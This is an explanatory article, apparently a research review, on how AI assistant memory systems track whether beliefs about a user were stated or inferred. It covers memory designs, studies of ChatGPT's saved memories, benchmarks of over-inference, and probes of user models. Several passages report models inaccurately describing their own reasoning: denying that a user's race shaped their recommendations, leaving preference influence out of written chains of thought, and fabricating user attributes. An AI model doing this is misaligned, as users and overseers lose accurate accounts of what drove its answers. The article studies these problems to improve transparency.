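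A hypothesis becomes a fact when its weight reaches 0.80. Suppose the lasagne request creates V as a hypothesis with a weight of 0.55. If the curry request supports it with η = 0.3, the weight rises to 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.685. In April the user happily accepts a vegetarian restaurant, which supports V with η = 0.4 and raises the weight to 0.81. (The starting weight and both values of η are invented.) V is now a "fact", although the user has never mentioned their own diet. It stays one even if its weight later falls, because PreCoMem never turns facts back into hypotheses. The label therefore mixes up source and confidence.

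PreCoMem uses the weights to rank beliefs for retrieval, but the model that answers the user receives their text without the weights, so a belief weighted 0.55 looks as certain as one weighted 0.95. The system keeps an unalterable copy of the original dialogue, with pointers from each belief to the relevant passages, which it can add as context. However, it updates each belief independently, so lowering the weight of V would not affect anything the assistant had concluded from V.

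Zep (2026), a company that makes memory software for AI agents, puts more emphasis on links to the raw material. Its software stores every message, document or record exactly as it arrived, as an "episode". Each derived fact lists all the episodes that contributed to it. When the software identifies "J. Smith" and "John Smith" as the same person, the merged entry keeps the links from both. If a later episode contradicts a fact, the software keeps the fact as history and records which episode contradicted it and when the fact stopped being true.

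In Zep's example, a patient's penicillin allergy appears in a hospital record, a lab report and an intake chat. Deleting the chat removes a preference that only the chat supported, but the allergy stays because the other two episodes still support it. In semiring terms, this rule joins all the episodes with plus signs, which means it treats each one as enough support by itself. That is right for the allergy, but if the model had needed two messages to infer a belief, the rule would keep the belief after one of them was deleted.

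Episodes can also carry tags, such as "verified", which facts derived from them inherit. An application can require that at least one of a fact's episodes has the tag or that all of them do. Zep recommends the looser rule for an allergy warning, where missing a real allergy is the greater danger, and the stricter one for a record that a patient has consented to a procedure. Neither rule would identify V as an inference, because both recipe requests are genuine messages from the user and V would inherit their "from the user" tag.

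Truth maintenance has also returned, at least in name. *Truth-Maintained Memory Agent* (2025) proposes checking information before it enters memory and putting contested content in a separate "Flagged Bin". This screening might catch a false statement, but V was a reasonable guess in March, and there was no reason to withdraw it until May.

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Doyle's original idea. Its system links each memory to what supports it and what uses it, and passes changes along those links. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the Sydney entry becomes "superseded". An assumption about commuting that it supported becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used the assumption becomes "historical only". The system deletes nothing, because the old address is still the right answer to a question about where the user used to live.

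Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 300 questions, some of which contained outdated assumptions. It made 3 errors, compared with 29 for the best of the other methods. Most of the benefit came from a separate check for these assumptions. Without that check, errors on the 100 questions designed to contain them rose from 3 to 50. When the researchers instead stopped PACMI from passing changes along the links, total errors rose only from 3 to 11, which could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each test case had just six old memories, so the model usually saw the new information alongside the affected memories anyway. The evidence for keeping old versions of memories was clearer. A method that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly, while every other method answered at least 95% correctly.

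None of these systems seems likely to withdraw V after the remark about the sister:

| System | Link to the evidence | What makes it withdraw or downgrade a belief | V after the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure | A provenance field | A newer belief that replaces it | Still active, with the status "inferred" |
| PreCoMem | Pointers to the original dialogue | A contradiction, or a lack of support while it is a hypothesis | Still a fact |
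| Zep | A list of episodes | A contradiction, or the deletion of every supporting episode | Still supported by two episodes |
| PACMI | Links between memories | A change to the belief or to a memory beneath it | Still active |

The remark doesn't contradict V, replace it or delete its evidence. PACMI also doesn't let new information directly replace a memory that is based on other memories, so V can change only if one of the recipe requests does, and the user really made both. The failure in May is in r, but none of the four designs gives the inference step its own record that the system could reject.

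### When a language model does the deriving

In a database, r would be a fixed rule, such as "anyone who buys two vegetarian cookbooks is vegetarian". A developer could switch it off and find everything that depended on it. A language model's inference is a single event that depends on the exact prompt and often on chance, so it is unclear what rejecting r should cover. If r means only the run of 10 March, the next run may read the same two requests and produce V again. If r means the model's general tendency to infer diets from recipes, rejecting it may also remove sound beliefs about what the user eats. De Kleer's nogoods suggest a middle course, in which the assistant keeps a note that these two requests are not evidence of the user's diet and includes it in later runs.

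Memory systems also tend to merge entries. An assistant might combine several beliefs into "The user is vegetarian, lives in Leeds and cooks most evenings". If the system records sources only for the whole sentence, it can't tell which messages support which part, and withdrawing the belief that the user is vegetarian means rewriting the sentence. Zep links individual facts to episodes, but it also writes summaries of people and things. Deleting an episode doesn't make Zep rewrite the summaries that other episodes still support, so a summary can still contain text based on a deleted chat.

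The hardest problem is establishing which messages produced a belief. A program can reliably log everything in the model's prompt, but the log only shows what the model was given. In a system like Mem0, which also reads earlier messages for context, most of the logged messages may have had no effect on the belief. The alternative is to ask the model which messages it relied on. This gives a shorter list, but the model may pick a message that fits the belief well and had no part in producing it. The model may also have relied on something outside the prompt, such as a generalisation from its training data about people who ask for lentil recipes.

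*Agent Zero Memory* partly addresses this when the assistant answers a question. The system records whether each item came from an inference, a document, a conversation or elsewhere, and the model can cite only items it opened while preparing the answer. If it can't find support, it has to decline to answer. However, a cited item may not support the answer, and the model may not have relied on it.

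PACMI's tests avoid this problem because people supplied the links between memories. Wang and colleagues say that inferring such links from raw text remains unsolved. They recommend testing how performance falls when the links come from a language model or contain deliberate errors. So far, their results show only what a system can do with correct provenance, which real assistants don't have.

### What the links cost

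The links take up little space. A thousand beliefs with ten 16-byte message identifiers each would need 160 kilobytes. Keeping the original messages takes more space, though text needs little storage. Zep describes recording the links as a small overhead compared with running the language models that extract the facts.

Those models can be slow and expensive. Flynt found that Zep took 897 seconds to take in 35 beliefs, or about 26 seconds each, and one belief took just over two minutes to become available. Searching took 0.14 seconds per query. *Agent Zero Memory* cites a finding by Mem0's developers that Zep used more than 600,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to take in one long test conversation. Both measurements come from competitors and cover all of Zep's processing, so they don't isolate the time or tokens spent on provenance. Zep reports that it recently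 cut the cost of this processing by 40% over six months.

If this work happens in the background, users don't have to wait for it, but corrections can arrive late. A user who mentions the sister and immediately asks for a restaurant may still get a suggestion based on the old belief.

Other designs need more computation when the user asks a question. With GPT-4o mini, PreCoMem used about 3,300 input tokens per question, compared with 1,600 for Mem0. It also answered more questions correctly (74% against 58%), but it is impossible to tell how much of either difference comes from its links to the original dialogue. In PACMI's tests, it needed 400 extra calls to a language model for 100 updates and 300 questions, whereas the other methods that update their memories needed 100. The additional 300 calls checked for outdated assumptions, once per question. Wang and colleagues suggest running this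 check only when the search returns a memory that is no longer active.

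## How much of what assistants store did the user say?

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all give users some idea of where the personal details in a reply came from. But their makers' help pages don't describe any label that separates what the user said from what the assistant inferred, or any confidence figure for either.

ChatGPT may show a "Sources" list under a reply, which can include past chats, saved memories, files and connected emails. OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the reply. Users can also read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but it omits some details, including some from sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually. If ChatGPT suggests only vegetarian restaurants in April, Sources might list the saved memory "the user is vegetarian" or the lasagne chat from March. Listing the chat would be more useful, because the user would remember who the lasagne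 was for. Either way, the user has to work out that ChatGPT inferred they were vegetarian from the recipe requests.

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes two kinds of recall. When Claude searches past chats, its reply links to the originals. Claude also saves a separate set of topics as memory during conversations. Users can read, edit and delete these topics, but the page doesn't mention a link from a topic to the chat it came from. Deleting that chat leaves the memory in place, so Claude can keep a belief about the user after its source is gone. Users can also import memories from another company's assistant, and Claude will probably never see the conversations those came from.

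Gemini comes closest to marking which beliefs the user stated. According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, a "Your saved info" label appears when a reply uses something the user typed into the settings or asked Gemini to remember. A "Previous chats" label covers everything else from past conversations, whether the user said it or Gemini concluded it. Google says Gemini sometimes shows either label by mistake. For connected apps such as Gmail and Google Photos, Google promises in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it used.

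In 2025, some users reported that ChatGPT's hidden notes about them included confidence labels. OpenAI's current help page doesn't mention these labels. Even if the reports were accurate, they describe a memory system that OpenAI has since replaced.

### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

The help pages don't show how many stored beliefs are inferences. Dash and colleagues could estimate this for ChatGPT because 80 people requested copies of their records under European data protection law and donated them. All were regular users, mostly from Europe and the United States, with at least 100 conversations each. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of them, or about 32 per person. In the conversations where ChatGPT saved anything, it did so after roughly one in eleven messages.

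Only 84 of these memories (4%) followed a message that asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. ChatGPT saved the other 96% on its own initiative. But OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* defines saved memories as details the user has "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember, though OpenAI's main help page now also mentions memories that ChatGPT saves because they seem useful. The researchers found requests by searching for terms such as "remember" and "note that", so they may have missed some, particularly as almost half of the 65 people mainly used languages other than English.

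The 96% of memories that ChatGPT saved without being asked include some that users stated themselves, so ChatGPT didn't infer all of them. For example, one user typed "I prefer work life balance", and ChatGPT saved that preference.

Dash and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate how well each memory matched what the user had said, on a five-point scale. The table combines the top two ratings. GPT-4o gave some of the example ratings after seeing only the current message, but the percentages are based on the user's full history.

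| Rating | Share | What the user wrote | What ChatGPT saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% | A request for help preparing for a job interview | The user is preparing for the interview |
| Logically inferred | 14% | A request for cheap meals that give more energy | The user wants more energy through a change of diet |
| Weakly supported | 5% | "Give me bands like Nirvana" | "User likes Nirvana." |
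| Unsupported | 4% | A request for a cover letter, with a file attached | The user's name |

For a person with 32 stored memories, this works out to about 25 that the user stated, four or five that are reasonable inferences, and three with little or no support. "The user is vegetarian" would probably be one of those three, since asking for vegetarian recipes is much like asking for bands similar to Nirvana.

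The paper's headline figure is higher. It describes 84% of memories as directly grounded in what users wrote, but this figure measures word overlap, the share of a memory's words that also appear in the text the researchers compared it with. The result depends heavily on which text they used:

| Text used for comparison | Word overlap | GPT-4o's average rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The current message | 47% | 3.4 |
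| Plus the user's earlier messages in the conversation | 63% | 4.11 |
| Plus earlier memories from the conversation | 70% | 4.11 |
| Plus memories from past conversations | 84% | 4.25 |

The last two rows count ChatGPT's own memories as evidence for new ones. "User likes Nirvana" has three words, and only "Nirvana" appears in the request, so the overlap is one third. If ChatGPT had previously saved "User likes hiking", the overlap would rise to 100%, even though the user had said nothing more about music.

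GPT-4o's ratings were much less sensitive to this. They rose sharply once it could see the rest of the conversation, as you would expect if users often give the relevant details a few messages earlier. Also showing it ChatGPT's memories made little difference. One memory can still support another, because the researchers told GPT-4o to treat past memories as evidence. A new entry such as "prefers vegetarian restaurants" could get a good rating because of an earlier guess that the user is vegetarian. But this probably accounts for only a small part of the 77%.

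The 77% figure has other weaknesses. Dash and colleagues chose GPT-4o to judge the memories partly because participants had originally talked to it, so it may have made the same assumptions when judging the memories as when writing them. Two of the researchers checked 50 ratings and agreed with about 94% of them, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. The scale also has no category for observed beliefs. One user asked what a line by Schopenhauer meant, and ChatGPT saved that the user was exploring Schopenhauer's concept of the subject. GPT-4o classified this as an inference, but it is close to a plain record of what the user did.

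A high rating means only that a memory follows from the text, not that it is true. A memory that drops a hedge could still count as a paraphrase.

Most importantly, the study covers ChatGPT's older list of saved memories. OpenAI says that these relied on strong cues, whereas the newer system draws on context that comes up naturally across many chats. The newer system could therefore store more inferences, though nobody outside OpenAI appears to have measured this.

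### What models make up when asked to be personal

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, got much worse results from a different kind of test. Their benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 invented users, each with a profile of 15 attributes. A model sees only three facts about the user, such as "I work as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle." It then has to complete six tasks:

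- write a dating profile
- plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city
- write a letter of recommendation
- choose a birthday gift
- describe the user's home
- say what stresses the user most.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, picked out every claim in the replies about the user and sorted each one into one of four categories. The shares are averages across 12 models.

| Category | Share | Example claim | What the user had said |
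|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 26% | Enjoys rock climbing | Went climbing at the weekend and loved it |
| Reasonable inference | 33% | Might be a night owl | Was still watching anime at 4 a.m. |
| Stereotype | 11% | Has a modern, functional apartment | Is a software engineer |
| Fabricated | 31% | Wants to meet someone who shares their passion for adventure | Went climbing and has a cat |

Stereotypes and fabrications together count as over-inference. Across 143,616 claims, the over-inference rate ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers and agreed with the judge on whether a claim was over-inference in 95% of cases.

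The task affected the over-inference rate more than the choice of model did. The rate was 27% for the gift, 29% for the dating profile, about 40% for the weekend plan and the source of stress, 48% for the letter and 58% for the home. Someone who asks an assistant to guess what their home looks like without having said anything about it is asking it to invent details. A letter of recommendation also needs achievements, and the prompt told the model to make it convincing. The letter and home tasks produced 40% of all the claims because the replies contained many details. Without these two tasks, the overall rate would still be about 34%, down from 42%.

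The scoring rules also inflate the rate, because Claude Opus 4.7 could not count the user's request as evidence. In the last row of the table, for instance, the claim that the user wants to meet someone is labelled fabricated, but it would be a fair conclusion about a person who had asked for a dating profile. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are an upper bound for tasks that presuppose something about the user, but defend the rule by arguing that an assistant has no special access to what users intend. That is a good reason not to treat a request for a vegetarian recipe as proof of the user's diet, but the request is still some evidence.

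The same models did far better when Sun and colleagues asked them directly what they could reasonably infer from the three facts. Only 0.7% to 4.6% of their answers were incorrect. The researchers conclude that models can recognize some inferences as unwarranted but make them anyway when nobody is checking. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the direct question let models choose what to list, so they could leave out the user's home, which the other task required them to describe. The two rates may also measure different things, since a claim can lack support without being incorrect.

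Either way, the gap means that an assistant that needs beliefs to store should ask the model what follows from the conversation, not extract them from a dating profile or letter that the model wrote for the user.

### Can a model catch its own over-inference?

One safeguard is to have the model check its own claims before saving them. In MirageBench, each model reread its replies and sorted the claims into the same four categories. Qwen3-8B labeled 13% of its claims as over-inference, while the judge labeled 49%. Kimi K2.5 overcounted, labeling 58% compared with the judge's 43%.

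Across the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it. The rank correlation was −0.60, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exactly reversed. Sun and colleagues call this the Self-Monitoring Inversion, but describe it as exploratory because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06. The result also depends heavily on two weaker models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini. Without them, the correlation recalculated from the published rates is only −0.33. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that a model's own count is a poor guide to whether it over-infers more than another model does.

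Self-checks were more useful for comparing replies from the same model. When one reply had an above-average amount of over-inference and the other had a below-average amount, the self-check ranked the first as worse at least 75% of the time for eight of the 12 models. For Qwen3-8B, it did so only 58% of the time, little better than chance.

This doesn't establish that a model can tell which of its individual beliefs are guesses. The comparison was between whole replies, so a model could do well just by flagging more claims in descriptions of homes than in gift suggestions. The model and the judge also extracted different sets of claims, which couldn't be matched one by one. GPT-5.5 found about 34 claims per reply in its own writing, while the judge found 12.

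### Why the two studies differ

The closest equivalent to MirageBench's 42% is the 9% of ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues found to be weakly supported or unsupported. Most of the difference seems to come from what each study counted and how much the models had to go on:

| | ChatGPT memories | MirageBench |
|---|---|---|
| What the study counted | Entries in a memory store | Claims in replies |
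| When the model made a claim | When it judged something worth saving | Whenever the task called for one |
| Evidence about the user | Messages in the conversation, plus earlier memories | Three facts |
| Users | 65 real people | 150 invented people |
| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Stated or grounded | 77% | 26% |
| Little or no support | 9% | 42% |

ChatGPT didn't have to save anything, and even in the conversations where it did, it saved something after only about one in eleven messages. The models in MirageBench had to write something about the user every time and were told to be specific and personal. The 9% is therefore a better guide to what an assistant stores, at least for the older version of ChatGPT, and the 42% is a better guide to what an assistant may write when it knows very little about someone.

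Neither percentage measures how often a stored inference is wrong. GPT-4o rated the memory that a user likes Nirvana as weakly supported, but users who ask for similar bands usually do like Nirvana. To measure the error rate, researchers would have to ask users whether the memories about them were true, which neither study did.

The two kinds of claim can also mix. The details in a dating profile aren't stored beliefs when the model writes them, and the user may delete half of them. But a system like Mem0, which also reads the assistant's replies, could save one that the model invented. The user might also paste the finished profile into a later chat, where it would look like something they had said about themselves.

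### How guesses build up

Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot to see how inferences change over a longer conversation. Two invented users each sent eight messages, and the model updated a written memory of the user after each message. GPT-5.5's memory grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first message to 125 after the eighth. Claude Opus 4.6's reached 104.5. GPT-5.4 nano's stayed at about 15, but only because the model replaced roughly four-fifths of its entries each time.

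Some of this growth was inevitable because each message contained new information and the prompt told models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. The exact counts mean little with only two users. They also cover all inferred attributes, including reasonable ones, so they don't show that GPT-5.5 had 125 unsupported beliefs.

More worryingly, no model in the pilot ever withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it, even though the prompt allowed this. After the second message, GPT-5.5 recorded that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle". It kept the entry after the seventh, in which the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. That message makes the belief much less likely but doesn't directly contradict it, so a model that checks only for direct contradictions will miss it, just as it would miss the remark about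 cooking for a sister.

A third of the users in MirageBench fitted common stereotypes about their jobs or backgrounds, and a third went against them, such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts weights. All 12 models over-inferred more about the first group, at a rate of 45% overall, compared with 37% for the second. This is probably because an unusual detail among the three facts made the models less likely to assume the rest of the user's life was typical. If a user happens to mention only typical things about themselves, an assistant is more likely to fill the gaps in their profile with stereotypes.

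Sun and colleagues cite work by Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), among others, in which models kept stereotyped inferences about users even after the users had said something different about themselves. They also cite *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) as part of the evidence that errors in earlier inferences carry over into later turns and other subjects. For example, an assistant that wrongly decides someone is vegetarian could then make assumptions about their health, politics or taste in birthday presents.

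Consolidation can make this worse. Bensal and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Sun and colleagues, found that compressing conversations into memories can preserve a misconception while losing the context that clarified it. A user who explains in March that the lasagne is for a sister could still end up with an entry that mentions only the vegetarian food.

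## Does the model know where its beliefs about the user came from?

An entry that has lost its context would do less harm if the model could still work out where it came from. This looks easy while the original conversation is in the prompt, because markers separate the user's messages from the assistant's replies, so the model can check whether the user ever wrote "I'm vegetarian". In a later chat, the model may have only the entry itself.

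People also have to work out where their memories came from, and psychologists call this ability source monitoring. In 1981, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye described one part of it, reality monitoring, which is the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined. Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay extended the account in 1993 to other sources, such as which of two people made a remark. On their account, memories carry no source labels, so people judge where a memory came from by its qualities. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) summarises the main cues. Memories of real events tend to contain more perceptual detail, and memories of one's own ideas more traces of thinking.

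If you believe that a friend is vegetarian, you may remember her telling you over lunch, or you may remember noticing that she never orders meat. If you reached the conclusion without effort, you will remember little of the thinking behind it, and you may later feel sure that she told you. In experiments, people do much better than chance at telling these sources apart, but they often mistake their own ideas for things somebody showed them.

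### Whose word was it?

Ranjan and colleagues ran a version of these experiments on six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In half the trials, the model received a pair of words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to come up with a second. In both cases, it then had to judge whether the second word was external (supplied to it) or internal (its own), and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

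When asked about sources straight after each pair, all six models recognised all their own words. Their results for supplied words varied, mainly because some models miscopied a word and then failed to recognise it as supplied. In a delayed test, each model worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. The models correctly identified 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own. Guessing would get half of each right, so they were often crediting their own words to the user.

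This direction is more harmful for an assistant because it leads the assistant to treat something it inferred as something the user said. An assistant that inferred a user's diet and wrote "since you're vegetarian, try the lentils" in March could tell the user in April, "You mentioned that you're vegetarian."

Individual models differed widely from these averages. Ranjan and colleagues also calculated d′, which measures how well a model separates the two sources regardless of which answer it favours. A model with a d′ of 0 can't separate them, and one with a d′ of 2 gets about 84% of each kind right if it favours neither answer. Most of the models scored about 0, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.0 with 10 pairs and 1.6 with 20. At the other extreme, one version of Gemma 3 27B called every one of its own words external in 376 of 400 runs.

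Telling the models after each answer whether it was right did not improve their average accuracy, which stayed at about 57%. It did remove their preference for "external", making accuracy equal for both kinds of word. Llama 3.3 70B improved slightly with 10 pairs, but Gemma 3 12B started giving more wrong answers than right ones. Feedback also made the models miscopy more of the supplied words.

Across the delayed tests, the models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, with averages 0.001 points apart on the six-point scale. They were slightly more confident in right answers than in wrong ones without feedback, and slightly less confident with it. So a developer who stored a source only when the model was sure of it would have discarded right and wrong answers at about the same rate.

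These results may understate what current assistants can do. The researchers did not test any of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and one of the six models they tested clearly succeeded, which suggests that the task is possible for language models. Word pairs also offer fewer clues than ordinary conversation, where a sentence that begins "I'm" is easy to recognise as the user's. The researchers left the context length, which limits how much text a model can read at once, at their software's default. If that was too short for the longer conversations, the models would have lost access to some of the pairs before the test.

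An assistant's task is harder in other ways. The models in the experiment chose between two possible sources and had one conversation to search, while a memory store covers months of chats and its sources can include a cousin's email or a friend's CV.

### What a signature does

A simple way to help the model is to label text with its source. Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, tested this with pairs of identical small models. Each copy read a private card that assigned it a priority for choosing a delivery service, such as fastest delivery or highest reliability. Xu then passed information from one copy to the other and asked the receiver which priority it had been assigned at the start.

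In two conditions, the sender wrote a short reflection on its decision, and Xu placed this after the receiver's card, with or without the sender's name. In the others, the receiver read the sender's cache instead of text. A cache holds the internal results that a model stores as it reads so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. The table gives the share of answers in which the receiver named the sender's priority as its own.

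| How the information arrived | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Signed message | 0% | 0% |
| Unsigned message | 14.6% | 0% |
| Cache laid over the receiver's own | 49.3% | 49.1% |
| Cache placed in front of the receiver's own | 5.0% | 43.4% |

Ordinary memory systems insert text into the prompt, so the message conditions are closer to what an assistant does. A signature removed all of the errors in those conditions, and in most answers the receiver also said the priority was the sender's. The signature adds only a few words, and a program can add it automatically because it knows who sent each message. The evidence is thin, though, because only one of the two models needed the signature, and confusing two sets of instructions is not quite the same as confusing a user's statement with an assistant's guess.

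The cache results matter for developers who want to pass memories between models without converting them to text. The sender's card contained its owner's name, and rewriting the card in the third person barely reduced the errors. Moving the cache in front helped Qwen3-4B a great deal, but it also made the receiver less likely to attribute the sender's priority to the sender. The receiver couldn't detect the problem either. When asked whether somebody had inserted another participant's memory into its own, it answered yes about as often when the inserted memory was a copy of its own as when it came from another participant.

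### Reading beliefs that nobody wrote down

A signature can only be attached to text, and some of a model's beliefs about its user are never written down. When Alice asks for help with an email about sick leave, the model may guess that she has an office job and choose its wording accordingly, without mentioning or storing the guess. Researchers look for such beliefs in the model's internal activity.

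A language model represents each token it reads as a list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer. In Llama 2 Chat 13B, the list has 5,120 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, for example that the user is female. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on conversations where they know the answer, and can then apply the probe to new conversations.

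Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from this model. The training conversations came from language models playing the part of users. They then built TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard that displayed the four readings, each with a confidence percentage, and let people change them. In a study with 19 people, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average after six turns. The dashboard wrongly showed one man as female, which matched the chatbot's suggestions that he wear dresses.

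TalkTuner gave a confidence figure but no source, so the man could not see which of his messages had led to the reading. A probe calculates its answer from activations that already combine everything in the conversation.

It is also unclear how much the probes' high scores revealed about the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained simple classifiers on the same invented conversations, using only how often words and short strings of letters occurred. They did about as well as the probes without using a language model at all:

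| Attribute | Chen and colleagues' probes | Garg's word counts | Always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 25% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 50% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | 33% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% | 33% |

If word counts are enough to identify the user's age group, a probe could succeed by picking up the same words from the activations, even if the model had drawn no conclusion about age. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence in other experiments, where they changed the activations and looked at the effect on replies. When they pushed the activations towards low socioeconomic status, the chatbot stopped suggesting direct flights to Hawaii and claimed there weren't any. This shows that such a belief can change a reply when researchers put it there, but not that the model would have formed it from the conversation.

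Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used a method that depends less on invented users:

1. They showed a model a conversation, mostly drawn from real chats and adversarial prompts, and asked it multiple-choice questions about the user.
2. They compressed the model's activations after the conversation into 128 numbers.
3. They inserted these numbers into a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation.
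4. They adjusted the compression until the second copy gave nearly the same answers as the first.

The result represents what the model believes about the user, whether or not that belief is true. Probes trained on beliefs of this kind scored about 0.7 (1 is perfect) on new conversations. Probes trained on sentences in which users stated their attributes were almost perfect on similar statements but scored only about 0.4 on the same conversations.

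The gap could mean that models represent stated and inferred beliefs differently. If so, a probe might one day tell them apart. But the announcements were single sentences placed before unrelated tasks, and the probes may just have learned to recognise that format.

Holmov and colleagues also averaged all these user representations and interpret the result as the model's default user. In all three models they tested, this user was male, European, middle-income and apolitical, though the models held these beliefs with fairly low confidence. The average partly reflects who wrote the conversations. But if a model does fall back on such a default when it knows little about someone, its beliefs about that person don't come from anything they wrote.

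### Influence that models don't acknowledge

Users can also ask the assistant directly whether a belief about them affected its answer. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Stereotype or Personalization?* on seven chatbots, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. They generated 120,000 requests for advice on universities or neighbourhoods. Some stated the user's race, and others only hinted at it through dialect or a detail such as volunteering with a particular organisation. They then asked the chatbots, "Did my race influence your recommendations?"

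Even hints about a user's race changed the recommendations, mainly when users referred to things associated with a racial group. Dialect alone had little effect. The chatbots usually acknowledged the influence of race when a non-White user had stated it, but no more than 7.7% of the time when the user had only hinted at it.

The denials were often misleading. When users gave no sign of their race, the neighbourhoods GPT-4o recommended had 12.5% Black residents on average. When Black users revealed their race and GPT-4o denied that it had played a part, the figure was still higher, at 15.9%. It was 35.6% when GPT-4o acknowledged the influence, so its answers did distinguish large effects from small ones.

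*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) compared three open models' answers with the results of probes on their internal states. Simulated users asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that research had linked to stereotypes of particular groups. After conversations about stereotypically Asian things, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. But when the user asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time.

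Developers may have trained the models not to guess a user's race, which is a reasonable policy, but it means a direct question won't reveal the guess. Indirect requests sometimes revealed it. After a stereotypically Asian conversation, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for a story in which the user attends a festival from their own culture, and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Some of these inferences persisted even when users had said otherwise. When users introduced themselves as one gender and then talked about interests associated with another, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. The exact figures need some caution, because the researchers trained their probes on announcements, and Holmov and colleagues found that such probes are poor at detecting beliefs the model has inferred. The festival story is stronger evidence that the guess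 can affect what the user sees, because it doesn't depend on a probe.

Newer models seem to have the same problem. Holmov and colleagues cite *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study from the research organisation Transluce, which found that frontier models change their behaviour according to who they infer the user is but rarely mention it. Users also can't rely on the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) simulated an assistant that could infer a user's opinions from emails, messages, browsing and notes. In some cases the model adopted the user's preference without recording this in its written reasoning. The paper treats this as a gap in the record and does not claim that the models hid it deliberately.

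A model might get this wrong without any intent to mislead. To tell whether a hint changed its recommendations, it would need to compare them with what it would have recommended without the hint, and the conversation doesn't contain that information.

Researchers can compare conversations with and without a hint about the user from outside the model. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave five open models pairs of conversations that differed only in whether they contained hints about race, gender or age, then asked for film recommendations. Where hints clearly changed the recommendations, larger changes tended to accompany larger differences in the model's activations between the two conversations, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing that difference while the model wrote its reply reduced the hint's influence in some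 models, often by more than an instruction to ignore demographics did. The instruction sometimes increased stereotyping. However, the method needs a matching conversation without the hint, which an assistant talking to a real user doesn't have.

### When the topic matters more than the person

Most of these experiments used conversations that researchers or language models had written to contain strong hints. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from people who had reported their own demographics, and found much weaker effects. The researchers added a question to the end of each conversation, such as what salary to ask for. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the two most different groups averaged $342. Recommended salaries could differ by up to $20,000 between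 individual conversations.

The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. For example, one model's salary recommendations depended more on whether the user had been talking about job hunting or travel than on their age or gender.

The models were also poor at identifying users' attributes. On five of the seven attributes, Kimi K2.6, a large open model, did no better than always picking the most common answer. The exceptions were gender and English proficiency. Probes on two smaller models did better than chance but scored low. This doesn't conflict with Holmov and colleagues' results, because their probes had to match the model's beliefs about the user, which can be clear but wrong, while these probes had to match the facts.

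These findings make it harder to trace the sources of a reply. An assistant might suggest a lower salary after a chat about travel without having concluded anything about the user. In that case, the earlier chat changed the answer, but there is no belief to trace back to it.

### What a memory record can cover

The most reliable information in a record is what requires no judgement from the model. When the assistant saves an entry, the surrounding program still has the author and time of each message and can copy them into the record.

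Deciding whether a belief is stated or inferred takes judgement, because a user's message can support either kind. The best time to decide is when the model saves the belief, while it can still compare the belief with the user's original words. The label may still be wrong, since models in MirageBench were often poor at counting their own unsupported claims. Training might make models better at reporting on themselves.

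A record can't cover an inference that the model makes only while it is writing a reply. Suppose the user deletes "The user is vegetarian" from the memory store in May, but the assistant can still search past chats. In June the user asks for a restaurant, and the search brings up the two recipe requests from March. The model may again conclude that the user is vegetarian and suggest the same restaurants. A stored note of the user's correction, like de Kleer's nogoods, would prevent this only if the search retrieved it along with the requests.

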